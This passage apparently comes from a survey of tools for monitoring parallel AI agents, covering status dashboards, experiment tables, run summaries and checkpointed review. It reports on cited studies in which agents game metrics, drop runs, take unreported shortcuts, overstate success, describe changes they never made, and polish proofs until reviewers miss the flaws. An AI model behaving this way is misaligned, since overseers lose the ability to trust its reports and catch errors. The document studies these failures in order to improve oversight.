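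Unlike the ParallelPilot trial, this study compared people's answers with known facts. But the questions covered one finished trace at a time, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a problem in one of several live sessions. Finding a fact is also easier than judging the work. In one trace, the agent broke its instructions by copying answers to its practice questions into the prompt it was improving. The prompt scored 100 percent on the practice questions but 42 percent on the final test. Someone could look up the practice score correctly in either viewer and still think the prompt was good.

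AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that checks the session against a list of criteria and either marks it solved or tells the agent to continue. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient record. One check by the manager raised the completion rate from 10 to 26 percent for the smallest model, and from 44 to 78 percent for the model that improved most. The scoring program only checked that the files existed, so the figures don't show whether the contents were correct. Models also have trouble finding faults in long traces. On TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, leading models located only a small share of the errors, though newer models may do better.

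### Claude Code's agent view

Anthropic released a dashboard called agent view for Claude Code in May 2026, and it was still a research preview in November. It lists the sessions running in the background, with those that are ready for review or need input above those that are working or completed. Each row has the session's name, its age and a line about what it is doing or asking. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, the colours have these meanings:

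| Colour | Session icon | Pull request number |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Waiting for the user's answer or permission | Waiting for checks or review, or checks have failed |
| Green | The task finished successfully | Checks passed and no review is blocking the merge |
| Red | The task ended with an error | Not used |
| Purple | Not used | Merged |
| Grey | Stopped | Draft or closed |

An animated icon means the agent is working, and a dimmed icon means it has nothing to do. The icon's shape separately shows whether the session's process is running.

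The user can press a key to see a session's question or result and type a reply without opening the full conversation. Anthropic suggests this is enough most of the time, but the user has to open the session to answer a permission prompt. When the user opens a session, Claude gives a short recap of what happened while they were away.

The line in each row comes from the session's own output or from a small model that summarises it, so much of the row is the agent's account of its own work and repeats any mistakes in it. A session open in another terminal doesn't appear until the user moves it to the background, and helper agents that a session starts don't get their own rows. The "Completed" group includes failed and stopped sessions as well as successful ones, so someone who reads only the group headings could miss a failure, although a failed session has a red icon and Claude Code sends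 a notification if agent view is open.

Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* describes early users who start work on several ideas at once and return to a list of pull requests ready for review. It gives no figures on time saved or errors caught.

### Other ways to show progress

claude-view's *Mission Control* sorts Claude Code sessions into three states: "Needs You", "Autonomous" and "Done". This makes the screen quick to scan, but a session stuck in a loop has no category of its own. Agent Teams' *Agent Workflow* describes a task board that separately records whether the agent has finished and whether the work has passed review, so a task can be "completed" and still be marked "needsFix".

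*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to base reported progress on evidence. An agent writes a weighted checklist for each project, and other agents submit a short receipt whenever they finish something. The software accepts a receipt only if it refers to an item on the checklist and the supporting files are in the project and match their digital fingerprints. In the demonstration, 30 test runs make up 30 percent of a project. When an agent raises the number of completed runs it reports from 17 to 23, the progress bar rises from 58.4 to 64.4 percent. The bar is dark where receipts support it and lighter where it still relies on an agent's estimate. If a supporting file later changes, the software flags the project.

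This makes it harder to mistake activity for progress. One of the researchers' own hardware projects stood at 25 percent even though all 30 component checks had passed, because the parts still had to be assembled and tested. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the agent submitted, and its result may still be wrong. The checklist may also be incomplete. If it omits partly filled orders, the order fix could satisfy every item and still contain the fault.

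About 30 members of the lab use the Desk. One workspace contained 36 projects, ten of them blocked or waiting for a decision. Ye and colleagues plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table, but so far their evidence comes from their own daily use.

### Misleading colours and too many alerts

Agent view could easily show the order fix as green in two places. The session icon turns green when the agent finishes without an error, and the pull request number turns green when the tests pass and no review is blocking the merge. Neither indicator shows whether the fix handles partly filled orders, because no test covers them. Anthropic tells users to review the pull request before merging it, but someone with eight green rows may rely on the colour instead. ParallelPilot's separate confirmation step is a sensible precaution, though clicking "Done" could become as automatic as approving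 permission prompts.

A stalled agent can also look productive. Suppose the agent keeps rewriting the cancellation code and running the same failing test. It keeps producing output, so a check for inactivity wouldn't flag it, and its row might read "Fixing the cancellation test" for 40 minutes. Agent view shows the time since the session began, not since the agent last made progress. A dashboard could instead show the time since the agent last got another test to pass or completed a step of its plan. This would sometimes flag an agent making slow progress on a hard problem, but the developer could check that quickly.

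Alerts can also become too frequent to be useful. Five agents that together deliver 15 results an hour produce 15 completion alerts, plus any alerts for questions or errors. If all the alerts look the same, the developer has to open each one to see whether it matters, which is the work the dashboard was meant to remove.

The order in which a developer responds to waiting agents makes a large difference to their total wait. Suppose one agent needs an answer that takes one minute, another has an error that takes four minutes to sort out, and a third has finished a diff that takes ten minutes to review. If the developer handles them in that order, the agents wait a total of 0 + 1 + 5 = 6 minutes before getting attention. In the opposite order, they wait 0 + 10 + 14 = 24 minutes. The dashboard could also list the finished diff without an alert, since that agent has nothing left to do.

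Shortest first isn't always the right order, because an agent building on a wrong assumption should come before all three. But its row probably shows "Working", so a ranking based on state alone would put it last.

Even a correct and prominent alert may not stop developers from accepting malicious code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers and a coding agent that inserted malicious code. When a monitor explicitly warned the developers, 56 percent still accepted the code.

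## Tracking experiments that agents run

Experiments are harder to judge than bug fixes. Researchers now let agents run experiments unattended, such as training 40 versions of a model overnight, and each version gets a score. A high score may reflect a real improvement, a faulty test, or luck, since some of 40 equally good versions will score higher than others by chance.

### How an experiment differs from a coding ticket

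Suppose the trading company wants to predict which orders its customers will cancel. An agent trains a model on past orders, changes something, and trains it again. Nobody knows in advance what the right score is, whereas a developer usually knows what the right result of a coding ticket looks like. A mistake that raises the score therefore looks like a real improvement.

An experiment can also finish without an error message and still be worthless. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. In one case, a trained robot controller never touched the target object in 1,280 trials, yet every trial was reported as completing normally.

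The value of an experiment also depends on the other runs. A developer can merge one bug fix and ignore the others, but a score of 82 percent means little without the score of the baseline (the version the new one has to beat), the variation between repeated runs, and the number of versions the agent tried.

### What each row should show

A table of experiments therefore needs more than a name, a status and a score. The example below shows one row of such a table, with the columns listed vertically. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples.

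| Field | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Customers who have cancelled before are more likely to cancel again | A result that doesn't answer the question |
| Change from the baseline | Adds each customer's number of past cancellations | Two changes made at once |
| Data split | Trained on January to June, scored on July, August not yet used | Test data that the agent used to choose a model |
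| Metric and version | Share of orders predicted correctly, scoring program 3 | Scores that aren't comparable |
| Seeds | 5 runs, average 80.4%, standard deviation 1.0 | A lucky run |
| Cost | 6 hours on one graphics processor | A gain that comes from more computing |
| Status | 5 of 5 runs finished and scored | Missing runs |
| Departures from the plan | Trained on 20,000 orders instead of 200,000 | A shortcut |
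| Code and logs | Links to the exact code version and the raw output | Anything the row leaves out |

An agent's departures from the plan are easy to miss. A researcher interviewed for *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Sun and colleagues report that when a training run took too long, their coding agent sometimes switched to a simpler method without telling the agent in charge of the experiment.

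Software should fill in as much of the row as it can, because an agent that takes a shortcut may not report it. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a system that stores each candidate solution's code version and scores, along with the agent's plan and the command that started the run. With these records, a program can compare the planned number of samples with the number in the command. The agent or the researcher still has to supply the hypothesis.

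### A misleading leaderboard

Suppose an agent tests 40 variants of the cancellation model, and none of them has any real effect. Each would score 80 percent on average over many runs, the same as the baseline, but single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The agent runs each variant once and sorts the results:

| Place | Variant | Score on July's orders |
|---|---|---|
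| 1 | 17 | 82.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 31 | 81.5% |
| … | … | … |
| 40 | 22 | 77.8% |

Variant 17's 2.2-point lead over the baseline is what chance alone would produce. If the scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best of 40 lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A single variant that is no better than the baseline would score 82.2 percent or more about 1.4 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 40 such variants does so is 1 − 0.986⁴⁰, or about 43 percent.

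The first correction is to show the number of attempts next to the winning score, along with the best score to expect by chance:

| Variants tried | Expected best score if none has an effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.5% |
| 40 | 82.2% |
| 100 | 82.5% |
| 1,000 | 83.2% |

With 40 attempts, the best score would have to be about 83.0 percent for chance to produce it less than 5 percent of the time. This is only a guide, because very similar variants tend to score high by chance together and so count as fewer than 40 separate attempts.

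The second correction is to rerun the winner with a new seed on orders that weren't used to choose it. Its expected score is then 80 percent, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. A new seed on July's orders wouldn't be enough, because variant 17 may happen to suit that month.

Rerunning only the winner can miss a real improvement, however. If one of the 40 variants really were 2 points better than the others, it would come first only about 45 percent of the time, but it would be in the top five about 78 percent of the time. The agent could therefore rerun each of the top five on four fresh sets of orders, which takes 20 more runs. Picking the best of those five averages still inflates the score, but only by about 0.6 points if none of the variants has an effect. Running the variant with the best average once more, on unused orders, gives a score without this bias.

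Agents can make the same mistake when they choose which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They reversed the test scores of five finished experiments, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the other results were weak. Test scores should not affect that choice, because they are meant to show how well the chosen model does on new data. Software could prevent this by hiding test scores until the agent has recorded its choice.

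### Errors that a status column hides

Better state detection can catch some simple failures. Sun and colleagues' agents would start a five-hour job, check on it five hours later, and find that it had crashed after five seconds. A check after a few minutes would have caught this. The four errors below are harder to find because the run finishes. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example | What software can check | What a researcher has to judge |
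|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | The model uses a refund field that the company fills in only after a cancellation | Whether any order is in both the training and the test data | Whether each field would be known when the model makes its prediction |
| Changed metric | The agent stops counting partly filled orders | Whether every row used the same scoring program | Whether the score measures what the company cares about |
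| Dropped runs | The agent leaves 28 of 40 variants out of the table | Whether every run that started has a row | Whether there was a good reason to exclude a run |
| Untuned baseline | The agent tries 40 settings for the new model and one for the baseline | Whether both had the same number of attempts and computing time | Whether those settings gave the baseline a fair chance |

**Leaked test data.** To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels in the data they gave the two systems. With 30 percent flipped, even a perfect method should score only 70 percent, so a clearly higher score is a warning sign. They found no evidence that either system had looked at the test data. But one run scored 71 percent, and its code showed that the agent had tested on only part of the data. In another run, the agent made up its own dataset to save time. The finished papers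 mentioned neither shortcut. A research team could use flipped labels as an automatic check, though the check would miss a leak that raises a score from 55 to 65 percent.

An agent's score can improve because the metric has changed. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the success rate rose from zero to 100 percent because the system had quietly weakened its definition of success. In another, the system came to accept a tracking error of five metres. Stopping the agent from changing the scoring program can prevent this. Zhao and colleagues did so when they tested AgentGUI on an image classification task, where the agent had to train its model against a fixed scorer. A fixed scorer keeps the scores comparable, but it may measure the wrong thing. For example, a model could predict more orders correctly overall while missing more of the large ones, which may matter most to the company.

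**Dropped runs.** Runs can also disappear by accident. Sun and colleagues describe finished evaluations that never reached the results table, so the agent reading the table treated them as if they had never run. Missing runs also make the correction for the number of attempts too small. If the table shows only 12 of the 40 variants, the best score expected by chance is calculated as 81.6 percent, and variant 17's 82.2 percent looks more impressive than it is. The software that starts the jobs should therefore create each row before the run begins and prevent the agent from deleting it.

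**Untuned baseline.** Even if a new model is only as good as the baseline, the best of its runs with 40 different settings beats a single baseline run by an average of 2.2 points. Sun and colleagues also found agents comparing models run under different conditions, such as different numbers of trials. They say only a human scientist can notice this fault. That seems too pessimistic when the conditions are in the settings, because a program can compare settings. *AgentEconomist* (2026), a system for economic simulations, shows the settings of its experimental groups side by side, which would make such a difference easy to see.

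Other faults take more expertise to detect. In Luo and colleagues' tests, The AI Scientist v2 chose from 20 datasets. Easy datasets made up 18 percent of its choices when it wasn't given the best previous scores and 47 percent when it was. A program can list the chosen datasets, but a researcher has to decide whether they are a fair test of the idea.

Errors can also make a good idea look bad. One of Sun and colleagues' search programs had its reward reversed, so it explored the worst option at every step. When asked about the poor results, the system gave a plausible explanation but missed the bug. A researcher who checks only the top of the results table would miss it too, so inspecting a few surprising failures is also worthwhile.

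Sun and colleagues list 22 kinds of failure. They classify six as obvious, six as failures that a fresh agent would find by inspecting all the files, and ten as needing a human scientist. These are the researchers' judgements of their own system, and they don't report how often each failure occurred. They also class giving up too early as visible in one table and invisible in another. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show what share of invalid experiments software would catch.

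### Atlas: a tree of what the agent tried

A table makes runs easy to compare but doesn't show why the agent chose them. Atlas, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI, adds a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show which directions it pursued, put off or ruled out. Opening a node shows what the agent did and why, along with the papers, experiments and findings that came out of it. The researcher can also view this material as a list, timeline, table, plot, graph or set of clusters.

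Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions, and an agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. Each run produced an average of 170 items, mostly papers, and one run included 40 experiments. Each researcher then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer.

| Median rating | Chat and files | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
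| Could see what the agent decided and why (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Could make sense of what it produced (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, here from 0 to 20) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

The chat transcript also recorded the directions the agent had put off or ruled out, so the improvement came mainly from how Atlas arranged the information. Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas. Three found it easier to keep their place in the chat window than in Atlas, mostly because they were still learning to use it.

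Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people felt, and that the study doesn't show whether Atlas helps people verify results more accurately. The best sign that Atlas might help comes from one of six people who kept using it for about a week. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Most of the six stayed in the chat and didn't discover the other views on their own, so people may not use a display even when it could reveal an error.

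### The AI co-mathematician's workspace

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician applies similar ideas to mathematics, where agents search the literature, run computations and attempt proofs. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, illustrate it with a puzzle about the largest sofa that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners. The work goes like this:

1. The mathematician uploads a paper and discusses the problem with a coordinating agent, which writes down a research question and goals for approval.
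2. The coordinator starts a separate workstream for each goal. Here, one reviews the literature, one builds a search program and one runs the search.
3. Each workstream keeps a report that the mathematician can read while the work is going on. Notes in the margin explain where a claim came from and link to papers, code or other files.
4. Several reviewer agents check the report, and the workstream counts as complete only when all of them approve it.
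5. If they don't, the system marks the workstream as unfinished and displays a prominent warning with the report.

The mathematician sees the coordinator's messages and the reports by default, and can open the details of any agent's work. As with Groth's orchestrators, the mathematician relies on the coordinator to pass on what matters.

The workspace keeps failed attempts permanently. In the sofa example, the first search program is too slow and the reviewer keeps rejecting it. The coordinator describes the problem to the mathematician and asks for a better way to narrow the search. Later workstreams can start from the saved record of what went wrong.

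One early user, Marc Lackenby, benefited from a failed attempt. He was working on an open question about finite groups, and the system first produced a proof that it had marked as incorrect. He saw that the proof's strategy was clever and that he knew how to fill the gap the reviewer had found. The system then wrote up a complete proof. A dashboard that listed only successes would have hidden the failed attempt he built on.

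A report that passes review can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent can't repair an argument, it sometimes keeps revising until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. They call this relatively rare, but people can also find it hard to spot the remaining error. Mathematicians also tend to associate neat typesetting with careful work, which is one reason for the margin notes. The evidence for the workspace consists of case studies from a small group of early users, some of whom found it less effective. Nobody has tested whether it takes less time or catches more errors than an ordinary chat.

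### How little is known about catching invalid experiments

None of these studies mixed invalid experiments with valid ones and counted how many of the invalid ones people caught using each display. *Beyond Pixels* found that 11 of 12 researchers preferred its agent for exploring data, but that preference concerned interactive charts, not the agent's record of runs. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy only for looking up facts. *Human guided agentic research a research agenda*, a LessWrong post, reports that researchers struggle to manage even a handful of agents and don't notice when one reward hacks, meaning it gets a good score without doing the intended task.

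In the closest measurement, Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether automated research projects contained faults such as a changed metric or results selected after the fact. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time. This is a good reason to link every row to its code and logs, though the model still made mistakes with them, and a researcher with 40 rows to check may not open the links.

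## Summarising what an agent did

Most people read a summary of an agent's run instead of the full record. A summary saves time by leaving things out, but readers can't easily tell what is missing, and if the agent wrote the summary, some of it may be untrue.

### Six forms of report

Tools present an agent's work in several forms, and often combine them:

| Form | What the reader sees | What it can hide |
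|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every step, tool call and stated reason | A small error among hundreds of routine lines |
| Step summary | A line or two for each group of steps | A mistake within one step |
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | A wrong value in a sensible sequence |
| Cited answer | The result in prose, with phrases linked to screenshots or files | Sources the agent never looked at |
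| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist for the result, and the choices the agent made along the way | A requirement missing from the list, or a wrongly ticked one |
| Map of affected code | The parts of the program, with the changed ones highlighted | Whether the change works |

The trace, step summary and flowchart follow the agent's process, so they encourage the reader to judge whether the agent went about the job sensibly, while a list of requirements encourages the reader to check whether the result is right.

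### A change summary for the order fix

The agent fixing the trading system's order bugs might return the summary in the middle column below. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Stop orders from going through after the customer cancels. Don't change what we charge." | A misread goal |
| Changes | The system checks for a cancellation before it sends an order to the exchange. If a customer cancels part of an order, it charges part of the commission. 2 files, 34 lines. | Overreach, since the second change affects what customers pay |
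| Checks run | All 51 tests passed on the final version. Every test used a whole order. | A gap in the tests |
| Assumptions | A customer who gets 60 of 100 shares and cancels the rest owes $6 of the $10 commission. | A wrong guess about a rule that isn't in the code |
| Not done | No test with a partly filled order. No trial on the exchange's practice system. | Unfinished work in a job reported as done |
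| Evidence | Links to the diff, the test output and the lines that calculate the commission | A claim that the record doesn't support |

Some faults show only when the reviewer compares two fields. The commission change, for example, looks reasonable until the reviewer checks it against the request. Software should copy the request from the developer's message, because an agent that misunderstood the job would probably restate it wrongly.

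The entry for checks includes the test conditions as well as the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, along with naming the version that the agent checked, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In one of the paper's cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin for a coding tool called OpenCode and tested it with a stand-in for the real program, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in OpenCode. A faithful report would have given the test result and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in OpenCode.

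### Three studies of people checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to find out which forms of summary help people catch errors in Magentic-UI's work on the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the ordinary display, which lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots. Many found it wordy and repetitive, and some checked little more than the final answer. The errors they missed were small but changed the result. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. Another participant believed the log when it listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

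The second study compared three designs: a flowchart, a cited answer, and a list of requirements and assumptions. People judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were correct. With each design, they judged two wrong answers and one correct one.

| | Flowchart | Cited answer | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
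| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

People found errors least often with the flowchart and most often with the list. The flowchart emphasises the process, and a sensible process can make a wrong answer look right, just as a sensible plan can. Some people also accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting evidence. The list was the only design that clearly showed what the agent had failed to find.

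But each design had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the list may have been easier to spot. People also spent longer with the list and turned to the full trace more often (eight times, against four with the flowchart and two with the cited answer), so some of the improvement may have come from extra reading. On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

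For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the trace. The new interface marked each requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
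| Right judgements overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Based on counts of caught and rejected answers worked out from the paper's averages, the hit rate was 54 percent with both interfaces, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The result is very uncertain because so few people took part. The estimated effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The interval for the time saved when people caught an error also includes zero.

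People's confidence rose most with the new interface when they accepted wrong answers. With the ordinary trace, they were 1.4 points less confident about wrong answers they accepted than about correct ones, which might have prompted some of them to check again. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. They relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect these ticks made people more confident. A model that generated the list could add its own mistakes. On the other hand, many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit.

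### Mapping the affected code with Vibe-GUIDE

A diff doesn't show how the changed lines relate to the rest of the program. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a map of the program next to the chat with the agent. To draw the map, a language model reads the whole project and groups the code into at most about eight modules, by what it does rather than which folder it is in. Arrows with labels such as "feeds into" show how the modules work together.

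A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files. If the agent changes the module, it stays highlighted until the developer's next request. The developer can click on a module or an arrow for an explanation. In the order fix, highlights on both "Cancellations" and "Commission" would show at a glance that the agent had changed more than cancellations.

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the chat with the map or the chat alone. Each developer had an agent carry out three tasks on Python-Markdown, an open-source program for formatting text, with every task building on the one before. Afterward, they answered questions about how the code worked, which a language model graded. These are the medians for each group of eight:

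| | Chat only | Chat and map |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (0 to 16) | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Points for relationships between components (0 to 18) | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Points for exact locations in the code (0 to 5) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Time for the first task | 9.5 min | 10.1 min |
| Time for the second task | 14.5 min | 10.3 min |
| Time for the third task | 11.9 min | 9.6 min |
| Mental demand (0 to 6) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
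| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 18 | 17 |

Both groups scored only about a third of the points for features they had just built. The map seems to have changed what people understood more than how much they understood. Developers with the map did better on relationships, while the chat-only group did better on exact locations, which are easier to look up later. But developers with the map could still see it during the test, so they may have read some of the relationships off the screen. The confidence intervals for all three comprehension scores also include zero difference between the groups.

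The clearest difference was in speed. Developers with the chat alone took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for those with the map. The map may have saved developers from working out the program's structure again. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and recommend repeating it.

The study can't show whether the map helps people catch faulty changes, because every attempt passed its tests. The developers' behaviour suggests they didn't use it much for this. The map marked changed modules after 19 of their requests, and they looked into one of those modules only nine times before moving on. All eight developers with the map admitted they had accepted some changes without really checking them. They wanted diffs and independent tests for checking.

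### How agents' own reports go wrong

The simplest test of an agent's report is whether it matches the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. A program checked whether each description was long enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. It found a serious mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent.

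The researchers also examined 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. In 45 percent of them, the agent described changes it hadn't made. In 22 percent, it left out significant changes, and another 19 percent contained only generic or unfinished text.

Maintainers merged 28 percent of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80 percent of the others, but reviewers may not have noticed the false descriptions. Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that the agent never finished some of these jobs.

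The 1.7 percent figure is probably too low, because the program found only 55 percent of the clear mismatches in a sample the researchers checked by hand. It also couldn't detect false claims that the code works. Yang and colleagues looked for such claims by comparing reports with the full record of the session. Of 435 reports from real coding sessions, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The sessions came from developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the share may differ elsewhere.

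In a separate sample, they sorted 339 claims from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the problem. Some claims fit more than one group:

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but sent its work to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
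| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

The agents had often done real work and run real tests, but claimed more than those tests could show. A reviewer who confirmed that the 225 tests passed would still not have known that the work was in the wrong place. Sorting out a false claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the user's reading and thinking. These cases include only problems that users noticed.

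Agents also fail to mention work they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security faults, and to report how they had scoped the review. A program then checked the logs and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

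In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152, so about 80 percent of the incomplete reviews misled the user. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents raised coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32 percent of the defects when they covered every file, 58 percent when they falsely claimed to have done so, and 77 percent when they admitted a gap, though in that last case their users knew that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so their rates don't apply to ordinary jobs.

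One possible cause is training that rewards agents for appearing to finish. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which in 2025 attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews.

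### Who should write the summary?

The agent, a second model or a program that reads the logs can each produce a summary, and they are good at different things.

| Source | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its reasons, assumptions and rejected alternatives | It may claim more than it did |
| A second model | A comparison of the agent's claims with the record | It misses some false claims and flags some true ones |
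| A program that reads the logs | Files read and changed, commands, test results and versions | It can't tell whether the work meets the user's needs |

How well a second model does depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra agents' reports together with the records of the sessions. In one version, called FaithDetector, they guided it with the kinds of false claims they had found. In the other, they simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. The two versions judged the same 2,356 claims, and the counts below follow from the published rates:

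| | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 289 | 421 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 87% |
| Faithful claims flagged, of 1,872 | 78 | 42 |
| False alarm rate | 4.2% | 2.2% |

For example, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the user actually had to click a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this, but the simple question didn't. The comparison may make FaithDetector look better than it is, because the researchers' labels could share some of its errors. They also haven't tested whether its warnings change what reviewers accept.

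Logs are a better source for facts that software can count. The program that Smyth and colleagues used to measure coverage could add a list of unread files to every change summary. This would be useful because agents reported a planted defect 83 percent of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 2 percent of the time when they hadn't. But the program would have to count lines as well as files, because in 18 percent of the runs that covered every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

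A program can also organise the log around the agent's claims. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns recorded sessions into graphs that link each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. A reviewer can then go from the claim "All tests passed" to the test output without searching the whole trace.

A change summary could therefore combine all three. Software would fill in the request, the changed files, the test results and the links. The agent would explain its assumptions and what it left undone, and a second model would check the agent's statements against the log. The reviewer would still need to know where each part came from, since a test result copied from the log deserves more trust than the agent's description of it.

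### An assumption invisible in the diff

A truthful summary can still miss the problem. *The Flow Is Gone* describes how Copilot built a feature called autoqueue for Mergify, Danjou's company. The agent assumed that another part of the product, workflow automation, would always be on. Danjou reviewed the code every day and his team also reviewed it, but the assumption wasn't visible in the diff and they all missed it. The feature then failed for users who had autoqueue on and workflow automation off.

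A second model checking the agent's report might have found nothing false in it. The agent could have listed the assumption only if it had identified it as one, so an empty "Assumptions" field would have been weak evidence that it had made none. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study distrusted short lists for this reason. A map like Vibe-GUIDE's might have shown an arrow between autoqueue and workflow automation, but only if the model that drew it had identified the connection. Someone would still have had to ask what happens when workflow automation is off.

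The "Checks run" field might have been more useful if software had filled it in with the settings used in each test. A program can record that workflow automation was on in every test, whether or not anyone has identified that setting as important. A reviewer might then have noticed that no test had it turned off, though the list would be too long to read for a product with dozens of settings. Danjou thinks the reviewers missed the bug because none of them knew well enough how the parts of the system depended on each other. Rerunning the tests with workflow automation off would probably have been a more reliable way to catch this bug than any summary.

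## Reviewing the work at checkpoints and before accepting it

A developer who waits until a long job is finished to review it may find that the agent made a mistake in the first hour and spent five more hours building on it. Checkpoints are set points in a run at which software saves the work and a person reviews it before the agent continues. They limit how much work is lost to an early mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also argue for assessing agents while they work, because reviewing the output alone can't reliably catch their errors.

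### How checkpointed review works

Suppose an agent is redesigning how the trading system handles cancellations, a job of about six hours. The review could go like this:

1. The developer divides the job into parts that each leave the program in working order. The agent first records how many shares of each order have already traded, then changes the cancellation rules, then the commission, and finally the customers' screens.
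2. After each part, the agent runs the tests and stops, and software saves the state of the work.
3. The developer sees only what has changed since the last approval.
4. The developer accepts the part, asks for a correction, or rolls back, which returns the work to an earlier saved state.

If the commission is wrong because of a mistake in the third part, the developer can roll back to the end of the second. But if the first part counts cancelled shares as traded, all the later states contain that mistake, so the software should keep every state, not just the latest.

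Showing only the new changes shortens each review, but a new change can break approved code without altering it. So it is worth running all the tests at every checkpoint and reading the complete diff once before the merge.

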